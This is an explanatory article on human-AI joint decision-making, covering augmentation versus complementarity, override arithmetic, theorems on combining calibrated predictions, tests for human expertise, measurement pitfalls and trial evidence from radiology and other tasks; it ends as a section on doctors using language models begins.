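# Designing Human-AI Decision Systems That Beat Either Party Alone, and How Expertise Gaps Undermine Them

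## What it means for a person and an AI to decide better together

Human-AI decision-making is the practice of having a person and an AI system work on the same decision, and the research field that studies the results. Doctors read scans alongside a program's assessment, and loan officers see a computed risk score before they approve or refuse a loan. People and AI systems tend to make different mistakes, so a pair could be more accurate than either alone. But this rarely happens, especially when the AI is already more accurate than the person.

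One example is reading chest X-rays for a pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. It can kill, and its signs on an X-ray can be subtle. In *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs*, Ho, Wu and colleagues (2025) had 18 staff at a hospital in Taiwan read 125 X-rays twice, a month apart, first unaided and then with a commercial AI program that marks suspect areas on a heat map. They scored each reader by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen X-ray with a pneumothorax as more suspicious than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect reading gives 1.

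The three board-certified radiologists in the study scored 0.908 alone. With the AI's output they scored 0.933. The AI by itself scored 0.965.

The radiologists achieved *augmentation*, which means that a person performs better with AI than without it. They did not reach *complementarity*, which some papers call synergy, where the pair outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) recounts that interest in complementarity as a research goal grew after work by Bansal and colleagues in 2021.

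Three radiologists is a small sample, and the AI's lead over them when they worked unaided could have been due to chance. But the same order held in all six groups of readers, from specialists to first-year radiographers (the staff who take the images). Goh, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, found the same order among senior trainees in Singapore, who scored 0.85 alone and 0.88 with AI, while the AI alone scored 0.93, though the trainees' gain on this measure could also have been due to chance. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone likewise found that human-AI pairs did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

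Augmentation is easy to achieve when the AI is good, because a person can always follow its advice, as *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out. The junior radiographers in Taiwan improved from 0.607 to 0.837 with AI, the largest gain of any group, but they would have scored about 0.965 if they had copied the program's ratings. A vendor's evidence that a product makes doctors more accurate therefore doesn't show that doctors using the product are more accurate than the product alone.

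### Counting the cases

Let $L_H$, $L_{AI}$ and $L_{pair}$ be the average error of the person, the AI and the pair on the same set of cases. Augmentation means $L_{pair} < L_H$, and complementarity means $L_{pair} < \min(L_H, L_{AI})$. The two conditions differ only when the AI has a lower average error than the person.

Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, illustrate the room for gain with 25 imaginary cases. The AI gets 13 of them wrong, the person gets 15 wrong, and 5 defeat both. The rest follows by subtraction:

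| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 2 | 8 |
| Person wrong | 10 | 5 |

The 8 cases where only the person is right are the *opportunity* (32% of the total). The 10 cases where only the AI is right are the *risk* (40%), because a person who insists on their own answer in those cases makes the pair worse than the AI. Someone who always picked the right answer when either party had it would get 20 of the 25 cases right, so the *oracle ceiling* is 80%.

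A real pair has to decide without hindsight, and Hemmer and colleagues suppose that theirs makes 9 errors. That is fewer than the AI's 13, so it counts as complementarity. The net gain of 4 comes from correcting 6 of the AI's errors and adding 2 new ones. The pair corrects 3 of the 8 opportunity cases and 3 of the 5 cases that both parties got wrong alone, but it gets 2 cases wrong that the AI alone would have got right.

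A person and an AI can together solve a case that neither could solve alone. Hemmer and colleagues imagine a radiologist who suspects a malignant tumour and an AI that reports no cancer. The radiologist looks at the region that drove the AI's output, compares it with the patient's history, and concludes that the tumour is benign, a diagnosis neither had proposed.

Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, studies a stricter test, in which the pair must beat the oracle ceiling. The imaginary pair fails this test, with 9 errors against the oracle's 5. Ferrario proves that no rule that only chooses between the two answers can pass, because the ceiling already assumes that the better answer is chosen every time. The looser test seems more useful for a hospital deciding what to install, because the hospital's real alternatives are the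 doctor alone and the AI alone, but the ceiling is still worth knowing as a limit.

### Four ways to arrange the work

How much of the opportunity a pair can use depends on how it reaches the final answer. In the Taiwanese study, the program was an *advisor*, meaning that the AI recommends and a person decides. Most AI tools that American regulators have approved for clinical decisions work this way.

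In *deferral*, a rule instead assigns each case to either the AI or a person to decide. Rastogi, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making*, also call this routing, and contrast it with collaboration in which the person and the AI communicate about the same case.

In *hybridisation*, the person and the AI answer separately, and a later step combines their answers or chooses between them. Damar and Yaman (2026), in *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, did this with chest X-rays from 920 emergency patients, which one physician and one commercial AI system read independently. Their errors only partly overlapped. Combining their findings caught more real abnormalities but also raised more false alarms, so whether it was an improvement depends on how much harm false alarms do. A subtler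 method gives more weight to whichever party is more confident. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* applies this method to predicting the results of neuroscience studies, a task at which language models already beat people, to test whether people can still help.

The last arrangement splits a task into parts. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, give the example of loans: the AI analyses the data and scores the risk, while officers settle the borderline applications and explain the outcome to the applicant. (Handing over the borderline applications is also a form of deferral. Real systems often mix the arrangements.)

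### Why a gain is possible at all

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl described the classic case in which a person should overrule a formula. The formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken a leg. The formula may be excellent, but it doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare for anyone to have included them.

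The broken-leg example makes human judgment look somewhat better than it is, because a broken leg is certain, decisive and obviously relevant. Most of the reasons people find for departing from a formula are weaker, and someone who overrides the formula on every hunch can easily end up less accurate than the formula.

Hemmer and colleagues call Meehl's kind of advantage *information asymmetry*, meaning that one party has facts the other lacks. To measure how much such facts help, they trained a model to predict house prices from the address, the size and the number of rooms, but withheld the photographs. Online participants then priced 15 houses, first alone and then with the model's estimate. The model's average error was $163,080. Participants who saw a photograph were off by $200,510 alone, but by only $148,009 with the model's estimate. Participants without the photograph were off by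 $160,095 with the estimate, too close to the model's error to count as a gain.

A person who knows something the AI doesn't may still combine it poorly with the AI's answer. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history, which the AI had never seen. The history improved their readings, but the AI's predictions did not on average, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgment, although both were based partly on the same image.

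The other source of gain in Hemmer and colleagues' account is *capability asymmetry*, which means that the two parties process the same information differently. Their second experiment used distorted photographs of everyday objects and two AI models. They trained one model in the ordinary way and the other, the complementary model, on people's answers as well as the correct labels, so that it would learn the images people find hard. On the 15 test images, each model alone got 26.7% wrong and people alone about 30%. People paired with the ordinary model got 24.7% wrong, and those paired with the complementary model 14.6%. The opportunity for gain was 6.4% of cases with the ordinary model and 24.8% with the complementary one.

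The effect is large, but the researchers had picked the 15 images so that the two models would be equally accurate on them. On the full test set, the complementary model made more errors than the other model (33.75% against 26.66%). The experiment shows that an AI that errs where people are reliable can help them more than an equally accurate AI that errs where they do. It doesn't show how often errors divide this neatly in ordinary work. Rastogi and colleagues also criticize some experiments for pairing untrained online workers with an AI on tasks that demand expertise, where there was no reason to expect the person to add anything. They want designers to identify the difference between person and AI that they hope to exploit before they build a system.

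### When the person should disagree

To benefit from an AI's advice without adopting its mistakes, a person has to know when to go against it. An *override* is a final decision that contradicts the AI's recommendation. It is useful if the AI was wrong and harmful if the AI was right. *Over-reliance* means following the AI when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting it when it is right. One of the Taiwanese X-rays showed a skin fold that looked like a pneumothorax. The AI's output led some readers to drop the false alarm, but some of the junior radiographers still insisted on a pneumothorax, which is under-reliance.

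Economists use slightly different terms. Agarwal and colleagues call it *automation bias* when people give the AI's information too much weight relative to their own, and *automation neglect* when they give it too little. These terms describe a general tendency, whereas over-reliance and under-reliance describe single cases. A radiologist who generally gives the AI too little weight can still over-rely on it by following it on a scan where it is wrong.

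### Why keep a person in the decision

If the AI is more accurate and the person's overrides do more harm than good, the obvious choice is to let the AI decide. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* asks why a person should take part at all in such a case, ethical and legal considerations aside. Those considerations are a large part of the reason to keep a person involved.

People remain responsible for decisions made with AI, because an AI system cannot stand trial or lose a medical licence, and some laws require human oversight. Gonzalez and colleagues therefore start from accountability in their framework, which divides a team's work into reasoning, memory and attention. In reasoning, the AI checks for consistency and identifies hidden assumptions, while people weigh values and answer for the result. In memory, the AI stores and retrieves information, while people vouch for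 the sources and supply unwritten know-how. In attention, the AI scans without tiring, and people take the ambiguous or novel cases. A further layer, coordination and governance, covers who may decide what and when to refer a case to someone senior. People design those rules, and the AI keeps the records.

The scheme is sensible, but it consists more of proposals than of findings. Gonzalez and colleagues say that much of the evidence comes from laboratory studies, small deployments and early prototypes. Better models can also overturn the scheme's claims about what AI does badly, though not its claim that somebody must be accountable for the decision.

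Value judgements are another reason. Clinicians differ in how many needless treatments they would accept to avoid one missed pneumothorax. Both are errors, but an accuracy score can't determine how to weigh them. A system can also be very accurate at the wrong task. Rastogi and colleagues cite a tool that hospitals used to predict which patients needed care. It actually predicted what patients would cost, which led to worse decisions for Black patients than for white ones.

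People may also guard against failures that the AI's average accuracy doesn't reveal. Gonzalez and colleagues note that AI systems can fail silently and with high confidence in unfamiliar conditions, but also that human vigilance declines with fatigue, so this protection is imperfect. Protection against hidden failures is a reason to keep a person only if that person can tell a bad output from a good one, whereas responsibility and value judgements could justify keeping someone who adds nothing to accuracy.

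That ability depends on the *expertise gap*, the difference between the AI's ability at a task and that of the person who works with it or checks it. In the Taiwanese study, the gap in AUC was 0.057 for the board-certified radiologists and 0.358 for the junior radiographers. A junior radiographer who disagrees with the program is usually wrong and has little way to recognise the exceptions, so the safest policy for accuracy is to agree every time. A radiographer who does so has made the AI the *de facto decision-maker*, meaning that it formally only advises but its output settles the outcome. When such a system fails on an unfamiliar scan, its error becomes the final decision, under the name of the radiographer who was supposed to catch it.

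## Measuring whether the person can still add anything

Before building a joint system, a designer can measure the potential gain by having the person and the AI answer the same cases separately and recording who was right on each.

Take 1,000 yes-or-no cases, of which the AI gets 80% right and the person 70%. Suppose that their errors are independent, so that the person is no more likely to be wrong on a case because the AI is. Both are then right on 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of the cases, and the other cells follow in the same way:

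| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 560 | 140 | 700 |
| Person wrong | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The opportunity is 14% and the risk is 24%. Only 60 cases defeat both parties, so the oracle ceiling is 94%.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, derive a limit on the gain from such a table. Write $\Omega$ for the opportunity and $R$ for the risk. The ceiling lies above the AI's accuracy by $\Omega$ and above the person's accuracy by $R$. The distance from the better party to the ceiling is therefore the smaller of the two:

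$$\text{largest possible gain} = \min(\Omega, R)$$

In the example, choosing between the two answers can gain at most 14 percentage points. If the opportunity were 1%, even perfect selection would add only one point, and the project would probably not be worth starting. (Shi and colleagues measured an opportunity of 12.7% across eight sets of AI-safety tasks.)

The table suits answers that are either right or wrong, but a blend of two numerical estimates can be closer to the truth than either. If the person estimates 90, the AI estimates 110 and the truth is 100, the average is right. Ferrario shows that mixing in some of the person's estimate reduces squared error if the person tends to differ from the AI in the direction of the truth.

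### Why two accuracy figures are not enough

It is tempting to skip the table and compare the two accuracies. But an AI that is 80% accurate and a person who is 70% accurate can produce very different tables:

| How the errors fall | Both right | Only AI right | Only person right | Both wrong | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person misses every case the AI misses | 700 | 100 | 0 | 200 | 80% |
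| Errors are independent | 560 | 240 | 140 | 60 | 94% |
| No case defeats both | 500 | 300 | 200 | 0 | 100% |

If the person misses every case the AI misses, they have nothing to add, although the accuracies are the same as before. Shi and colleagues capture the difference with the *excess joint error*, the share of cases that both get wrong minus the share expected if errors were independent:

$$C = \Pr(\text{both wrong}) - \Pr(\text{person wrong}) \times \Pr(\text{AI wrong})$$

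Every point of excess joint error reduces both the opportunity and the risk by one point. $C$ is usually positive, because blurred scans and ambiguous questions are hard for both people and AI models. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between people's errors and AI models' errors. At that correlation, the opportunity in the 1,000-case example would shrink from 14% to about 6.5%.

### When a final decider beats the AI

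A person who decides with an AI as advisor doesn't know which cell of the table a case belongs to. Start from the AI's 800 correct answers. Every useful override adds one, and every harmful override takes one away:

$$\text{pair's accuracy} = \text{AI's accuracy} + \text{useful overrides} - \text{harmful overrides}$$

with the overrides counted as shares of all cases. So a person with the final say beats the AI only if their useful overrides outnumber their harmful ones. (Where there are more than two possible answers, an override of a wrong answer adds something only if it lands on the right one.)

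In the example, the person disagrees with the AI on 380 cases and is right on 140 of them, or 37%. If they overrode the AI at every disagreement, the pair's accuracy would fall to 70%. If they instead recognised half of the opportunity cases, they would make 70 useful overrides. To beat the AI alone, they would also have to defer to it on at least 171 of the 240 cases where they are wrong and it is right. This requirement gets stricter as the AI improves.

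Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a version of this rule for pairs in which the AI is more accurate and the final decision always keeps an answer that both share. They also compiled data from seven clinical studies in which clinicians answered alone, saw an AI's answer and then decided again. In one study, radiologists in Italy diagnosed knee injuries from MRI scans with help from a simulated AI. Over 1,548 decisions, the AI was right 80% of the time and the radiologists alone were right 76% of the time.

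The radiologists kept a correct answer when the AI was wrong 202 times, and kept a wrong answer when the AI was right 238 times. In another 12 decisions they abandoned an answer they had shared with the AI, 11 times for the worse. In total, 203 overrides were useful and 249 were harmful. Final accuracy was 77%, slightly better than the radiologists alone and worse than the AI.

The pair beat both parties in three of the seven studies. The clinicians alone were more accurate than the AI in those three, and less accurate in the other four. When the person is more accurate, the rule is reversed, and switching to the AI's answer has to help more often than it hurts. In a study of bowel lesions, 21 endoscopists scored 77% alone, the AI scored 73% and the final decisions scored 80%. The endoscopists switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one 827 times, and from a right answer to the AI's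 wrong one 540 times. Seven studies are too few to establish a pattern, but this one is what we would expect from the arithmetic.

### Why confidence alone cannot settle disagreements

An obvious way to settle disagreements is to follow whichever party is more confident. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that neither this nor any similar rule is safe in general. They assume that:

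- every case has a yes-or-no answer, and the measure is the share of right answers;
- each party gives a probability of yes and is *calibrated*, which means that of the cases to which it gives 80%, 80% really are yes;
- a fixed rule turns these probabilities into an answer and uses nothing else about the case.

A rule is *reliable* if it is never less accurate than the least accurate party, whatever the cases are like. This is a weak requirement, yet under the theorem every reliable rule follows the same party every time, except possibly when another party is completely certain. Averaging the probabilities, taking a majority vote and following the most confident party are therefore all unreliable.

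The method of their proof yields small counterexamples. Here are 16 cases:

| Cases | Right answer | Person's probability of yes | AI's probability of yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | no | 25% | 80% |
| 1 | yes | 25% | 100% |
| 12 | yes | 100% | 80% |

With 16 more cases in which the person and the AI swap roles, both parties are calibrated, and each alone gets 28 of the 32 cases right. Averaging the two probabilities gives a yes every time and is right in only 26 cases. Following the more confident party gives the same result.

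The rules fail because the AI is calibrated across all the cases to which it gives 80%, but not within the few where the person gives 25%. In those few, the right answer is always no. Someone who had recorded both parties' probabilities and the outcome for each earlier case could have learned this and got all 32 cases right.

Peng and colleagues see two ways around the theorem. One is independence, which makes a majority of jurors more accurate than a single juror, but nobody can guarantee it between a person and an AI. The other is to learn from data how both parties' predictions and the outcomes occur together. The exception for certainty also suggests a modest arrangement in which one party decides and the other corrects only obvious mistakes.

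This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that averaging usually fails, and a rule with no general guarantee may still work well on a particular task. The result doesn't obviously extend to questions with more than two answers, and a doctor who looks at the scan has more to go on than two probabilities. Still, the theorem assumes calibrated parties with no psychological biases, so human weakness is not the only obstacle.

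### Knowing which kinds of case favour the person

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, ask what has to be true of the cases for a pair to come out ahead. They divide the cases into kinds. On kind $i$ the algorithm has an average error of $a_i$ and the unaided person one of $h_i$. They assume that the combined error on each kind depends only on these two numbers and lies somewhere between them, so that it equals

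$$(1-w_i)\,a_i + w_i\,h_i$$

where $w_i$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the person. This leaves out pairs that find an answer neither party had, like the radiologist in Hemmer and colleagues' example.

Let $A$ and $H$ be the overall average errors, with the algorithm at least as good as the person ($A \le H$). The pair beats the algorithm when the average of $w_i(h_i - a_i)$ is negative, which Donahue and colleagues rearrange into a condition equivalent to

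$$(H-A)\cdot \mathbb{E}[w] \;<\; \mathrm{Cov}(w,\; a-h)$$

The left side measures how much accuracy the pair loses by giving any weight to the less accurate party. The right side measures how closely that weight follows the cases where the algorithm does worse than the person. The pair can't achieve complementarity if both parties' errors are the same on every kind of case, if one party is at least as good as the other on every kind, or if the person gets the same weight everywhere.

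Donahue and colleagues illustrate this with doctors who grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. In every scenario the doctors alone are off by 0.75 grades on average and the algorithm by 0.50. There are two equally common types of patient record, and each cell gives the figure for type 1 and then for type 2:

| Scenario | Doctors' error | Algorithm's error | Weight on doctors | Combined average error |
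|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in the wrong place | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Weight in the right place | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Right place, larger differences | 1.15, 0.35 | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.45 |

Only the last scenario achieves complementarity. In the middle one, the weighting was sensible, but the doctors' advantage on type 2 was too small to offset the loss from the weight they still received on type 1.

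The gap between the two parties' errors has to vary a lot from one type to the other, but the parties don't need opposite strengths. If the doctors are off by 1.48 on type 1 and 0.02 on type 2, and the algorithm by 0.53 and 0.47, both do worse on type 1, and the same weights again give 0.45.

Donahue and colleagues prove that a pair that achieves complementarity can't also improve on the unaided person for every kind of case, which can make the pair unfair. In the last row of the table, the error on type 2 rises from 0.35 for the doctors alone to 0.46 for the pair. If type 2 records came mostly from one group of patients, most of that increase would fall on that group, even though the average error improved.

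The person and the AI can reach the 94% ceiling in the 1,000-case example only if something observable, such as how confident each is, separates the 140 cases that only the person gets right from the 240 that only the AI gets right. If nothing does, the best policy is to follow the AI.

### Testing for knowledge the algorithm lacks

A large opportunity doesn't prove that the person knows anything. On yes-or-no questions, a coin toss would be right on about half of the AI's 200 errors, an opportunity of 10%. An expert with low accuracy can still have valuable information but use it badly.

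Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test that looks for the knowledge itself:

1. Pair up cases that are identical, or nearly so, in everything the algorithm can see.
2. Count the expert's errors across all the pairs.
3. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the expert's two decisions, then count the errors again.
4. Repeat the swapping many times and compare.

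If the expert knows nothing beyond the algorithm's inputs, the real decisions should do no better than the shuffled ones. If the real decisions beat nearly all of the shuffled versions, the expert must be using information the algorithm doesn't have.

The test was applied to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors there can use the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk that combines nine facts about the patient, such as blood pressure and haemoglobin. The doctors admitted 86% of the patients, although only about 42% needed admission, and their decisions were right 55% of the time. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and caught 98% of the patients who needed admission, compared with the doctors' 99%.

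The doctors' decisions appear to draw on information beyond the nine facts, even though those figures make the doctors look replaceable. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on all nine facts, swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair would have added an error in 42 pairs and removed an error in only 2. A split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. The doctors may have considered, for example, whether a patient takes blood thinners, which the score ignores.

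In the other 956 pairs, a swap would have changed nothing, so the test shows that the doctors knew something, but not that they knew a lot. The result also applies only to algorithms restricted to those nine facts. An algorithm that also used the medication list and the doctor's notes might capture what the doctors knew.

The test is hard to apply to images, because no two X-rays are identical. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) therefore looks for groups of cases that are *indistinguishable* to a whole class of algorithms. Within such a group, the predictions of any algorithm in the class are almost uncorrelated with the outcome. If an expert's answers do correlate with the outcome within the group, the expert is adding information.

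Alur and colleagues tried this on 500 chest X-rays, comparing eight leading algorithms with three radiologists at detecting atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung. The radiologists were no better than the algorithms overall. But all eight algorithms flagged 148 of the X-rays (29.6%) as showing a collapse, and the radiologists correctly cleared some of those patients. The researchers conclude that radiologists can improve on the algorithms for nearly 30% of patients.

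That seems too generous to the radiologists. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapse and 42 did not. One radiologist cleared 18 of the 42 false alarms but also dismissed 17 of the 106 real cases. Another cleared 8 and dismissed 7, and the third cleared 20 and dismissed 29. By the override rule, replacing the algorithms' answers with a radiologist's would have produced a net gain of at most one correct answer. The radiologists look better in the paper because it measures performance with a correlation coefficient, which is zero for an algorithm that gives every patient in the group the same answer. They do have information that the algorithms lack, but its value depends on how much worse a missed collapse is than a false alarm.

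*Discretion in the Loop* (2025) extends the 2023 test from predictions to actions. It tests whether college advisers' actions predict students' later outcomes in ways that administrative data can't explain. A positive finding is harder to interpret here, because an adviser's action can also predict an outcome by causing it.

### How the measurement goes wrong

The worst mistake is to fill the table with answers that people gave after seeing the AI's. Shi and colleagues found that groups of three people working unaided correctly answered 36.7% of the questions that an AI model got wrong. Groups that saw candidate answers from the same model correctly answered only 20.6%. Shi and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the two conditions, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but a table built from the assisted answers would have made people look much less useful than they were. Records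 from a clinic that already uses the AI have the same problem. The seven studies that Campagner and colleagues compiled avoid it because the clinicians committed to an answer before seeing the AI's.

Wrong reference answers distort this measurement more as the AI gets more accurate. Suppose that an AI is 98% accurate, a person is 80% accurate and their errors are independent. Among 1,000 yes-or-no cases, the person is right and the AI wrong in 16. Now suppose that 5% of the reference answers are wrong, at random. About 10 cases in which only the AI was right will now appear as cases in which only the person was right, so the person will seem able to correct the AI in about 25 cases instead of 16. Shi and colleagues required at least 90% of the reference answers in their datasets to be correct, which is reasonable for models that are wrong a third of the time but would be far too loose for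 one that is wrong 2% of the time.

Errors in the reference answers may also be systematic. In the atelectasis study, the reference answer was the majority opinion of five other radiologists. If radiologists tend to make the same mistake, that mistake will be scored as correct, and an algorithm that avoids it will be scored as wrong.

Small samples are a problem even if every reference answer is correct. If 200 cases show an opportunity of 14%, the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between 9% and 19%. Comparing the pair with the AI alone is harder still, because only the cases where the person overrides the AI are informative. If a trial of 1,000 cases has 40 overrides, a split of 25 useful to 15 harmful could easily be luck. Repeated readings of the same cases add less information than their number suggests. Campagner and colleagues report the largest gain of their seven studies,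 nine percentage points, for spinal X-rays, but the 288 decisions in that study cover only 12 images.

The human answers in the table also have to represent the people who will do the work. A vote among several people is usually more accurate than one person's answer, so a table based on panels overstates what a lone doctor can add. Shi and colleagues had a similar problem in one dataset, which had about seven unaided responses per question but only three assisted ones. The larger panels made unaided people look better than assisted people, and correcting the imbalance reversed the result. In another dataset, their software silently discarded 25.8% of the unaided answers because of formatting, but almost none from one of the assisted groups.

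### Whether complementarity is the right thing to measure

Complementarity is a yes-or-no measure of whether a human-AI pair did better than either member alone. Computing it requires known answers, so it can't help a doctor decide whether to trust the AI about the next patient. It is also relative, since a pair can beat both of its members and still be bad at the task, and it ignores the size of the gain and the resources needed to achieve it. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, published in January 2026, accepts these objections and defends a more modest role for the concept.

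Its argument starts from reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gets things right. A patient who can't check a diagnosis can still reasonably accept it if the doctor and the AI, working together in a set way, form a reliable process. A record of complementarity is evidence that they do, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. A doctor who always defers to a perfect AI is part of a reliable process, even though the pair can't outperform the AI. A pair can also outperform both of its members and still be unreliable. The case for reliability therefore needs other evidence, such as results for separate groups of patients, proper training and continued monitoring.

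This seems the right status for the concept, but it leaves open how long the evidence stays valid. New model versions change the AI's answers, and people's skills change too, so last year's table may be a poor guide to this year's pair. Keeping the evidence current requires recording the person's answer, the AI's answer, any revisions, the final decision and the true outcome for each case. Few workplaces routinely collect all of that.

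A more practical answer to the objection about the size of the gain and the time it takes is to report both. Suppose a doctor spends five minutes on each of 1,000 cases and raises accuracy by one percentage point over the AI alone. That is about 83 hours of work for 10 more correct decisions, or a little over eight hours each. That much time may be justified to catch a missed cancer, but it would not be to correct most paperwork errors.

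## What trials have found when people and AI decide together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) gathered experiments that reported scores for people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The search covered January 2020 to June 2023 and returned 5,126 papers, of which 74 qualified. Those papers describe 106 experiments, many with several conditions, and gave 370 results.

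The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy, error or quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to a common unit, Hedges' *g*. It is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a difference of 5 points gives a *g* of 0.5. By convention, a *g* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

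| Comparison | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better party | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| … where people were the better party | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| … where the AI was the better party | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| … in tasks of choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| … in tasks of creating something | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

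So the average pair achieved augmentation but not complementarity. If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.64 means that a randomly chosen pair would outscore a randomly chosen person working alone about 67% of the time. The pair would outscore the better party about 44% of the time.

The results varied widely. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that about 98% of the variation comes from real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the average effect of −0.23 is a poor forecast for any particular system.

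### Who was better to begin with

Results differed most depending on whether people or the AI performed better alone. In experiments where people were better, human-AI pairs outperformed people alone. Where the AI was better, pairs did worse than the AI alone but still much better than people working without it (*g* = 0.74).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the divide with two tasks from a single study, which used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI of the same accuracy for both:

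| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If people and the AI made independent errors, always picking the right answer when either had it would have added about 15 points to the AI's score on hotel reviews and about 14 points to the people's score on birds. The participants gained 9 of those points on birds, but on hotel reviews they scored 4 points below the AI. People who are right 55% of the time are barely better than chance, so most of the possible gain on hotel reviews came from lucky guesses, which nobody can identify. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it.

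*Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared people of different skill on the same task, with the AI's accuracy held fixed. The 58 participants came from Stall Catchers, an online project where volunteers help Alzheimer's research by watching videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and judging whether the blood is flowing or has stalled. Each participant judged 40 videos alone and 40 with recommendations from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time.

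| Group | Participants | Alone | With the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 16 | 51% | 67% |
| Middling | 33 | 68% | 74% |
| Strong | 9 | 88% | 88% |

The weak participants gained the most, but would have done better still by copying the AI. The middling ones roughly matched the AI on average, but varied widely. Of the 33, 13 beat it and 11 did worse than they had alone. The strong participants' skill protected them from the AI's mistakes, and they stayed well ahead of it, but they didn't get measurably better. Luck probably raised their unaided score a little, because Inkpen and colleagues used that same score to sort people into groups. In an earlier practice round, the strong group scored 83%.

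The kind of mistake the AI made also seems to matter. Inkpen and colleagues built three versions of the AI, all 75% accurate. One made both kinds of error equally often, one tended to miss stalls, and one tended to raise false alarms. The participants were much better at recognising flowing vessels (75%) than stalled ones (57%), so they could reject many false alarms but needed help finding stalls. Middling participants who worked with the version that raised false alarms improved from 70% to 80%, and six of those eight beat the AI. Only two of 12 did so with the balanced version, and five of 13 with the version that missed stalls.

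Eight people is a very small group, and across all 58 participants the choice of version made no reliable difference. Still, the pattern is consistent with Hemmer and colleagues' finding that an AI helps more when its mistakes fall on cases that people reliably get right.

### Creating things and splitting the work

About 85% of the results in the meta-analysis come from tasks in which people chose between set options, and roughly 10% come from tasks in which they created something, such as a text or an image. The average gain in creative tasks rests on only 34 results, so it could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is probably real.

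Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creative work divides more naturally because the person can supply the idea and the AI can fill in the routine parts. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each did the whole task, and the person then had to choose between two complete answers.

Only three of the 106 experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Their pooled result was slightly positive (*g* = 0.22), but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be anything from a real loss to a large gain. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend more research on this arrangement and less on explanations and displays of the AI's confidence, neither of which made a detectable difference on average.

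### What the averages leave out

Vaccaro and colleagues state several limits to their analysis. They included only tasks that the person and the AI could each do alone, so the averages exclude work that requires both. The participants ranged from doctors to online workers. The tests ranged from 15 images to 500, and the analysis doesn't adjust for the resulting difference in precision. The laboratory set-ups researchers choose may not resemble real workplaces. Journals might also be more likely to publish certain results, but a preference for successful teams would have made the overall average too high.

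Comparing the pair with whichever party scored higher also biases the result slightly against the pair, because the higher scorer probably had some luck in that experiment. This bias is unlikely to explain a loss as large as −0.54.

The more serious limit is the meta-analysis's age. Its search period ended only three months after OpenAI released GPT-4, so it contains little evidence about language models of that strength or later ones.

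### Doctors with language models

Much of the later evidence comes from medicine, where several trials have compared doctors with and without a language model, and three also scored the model on its own.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources, such as search engines and medical reference sites. Graders who did not know which doctors had access to GPT-4 awarded points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

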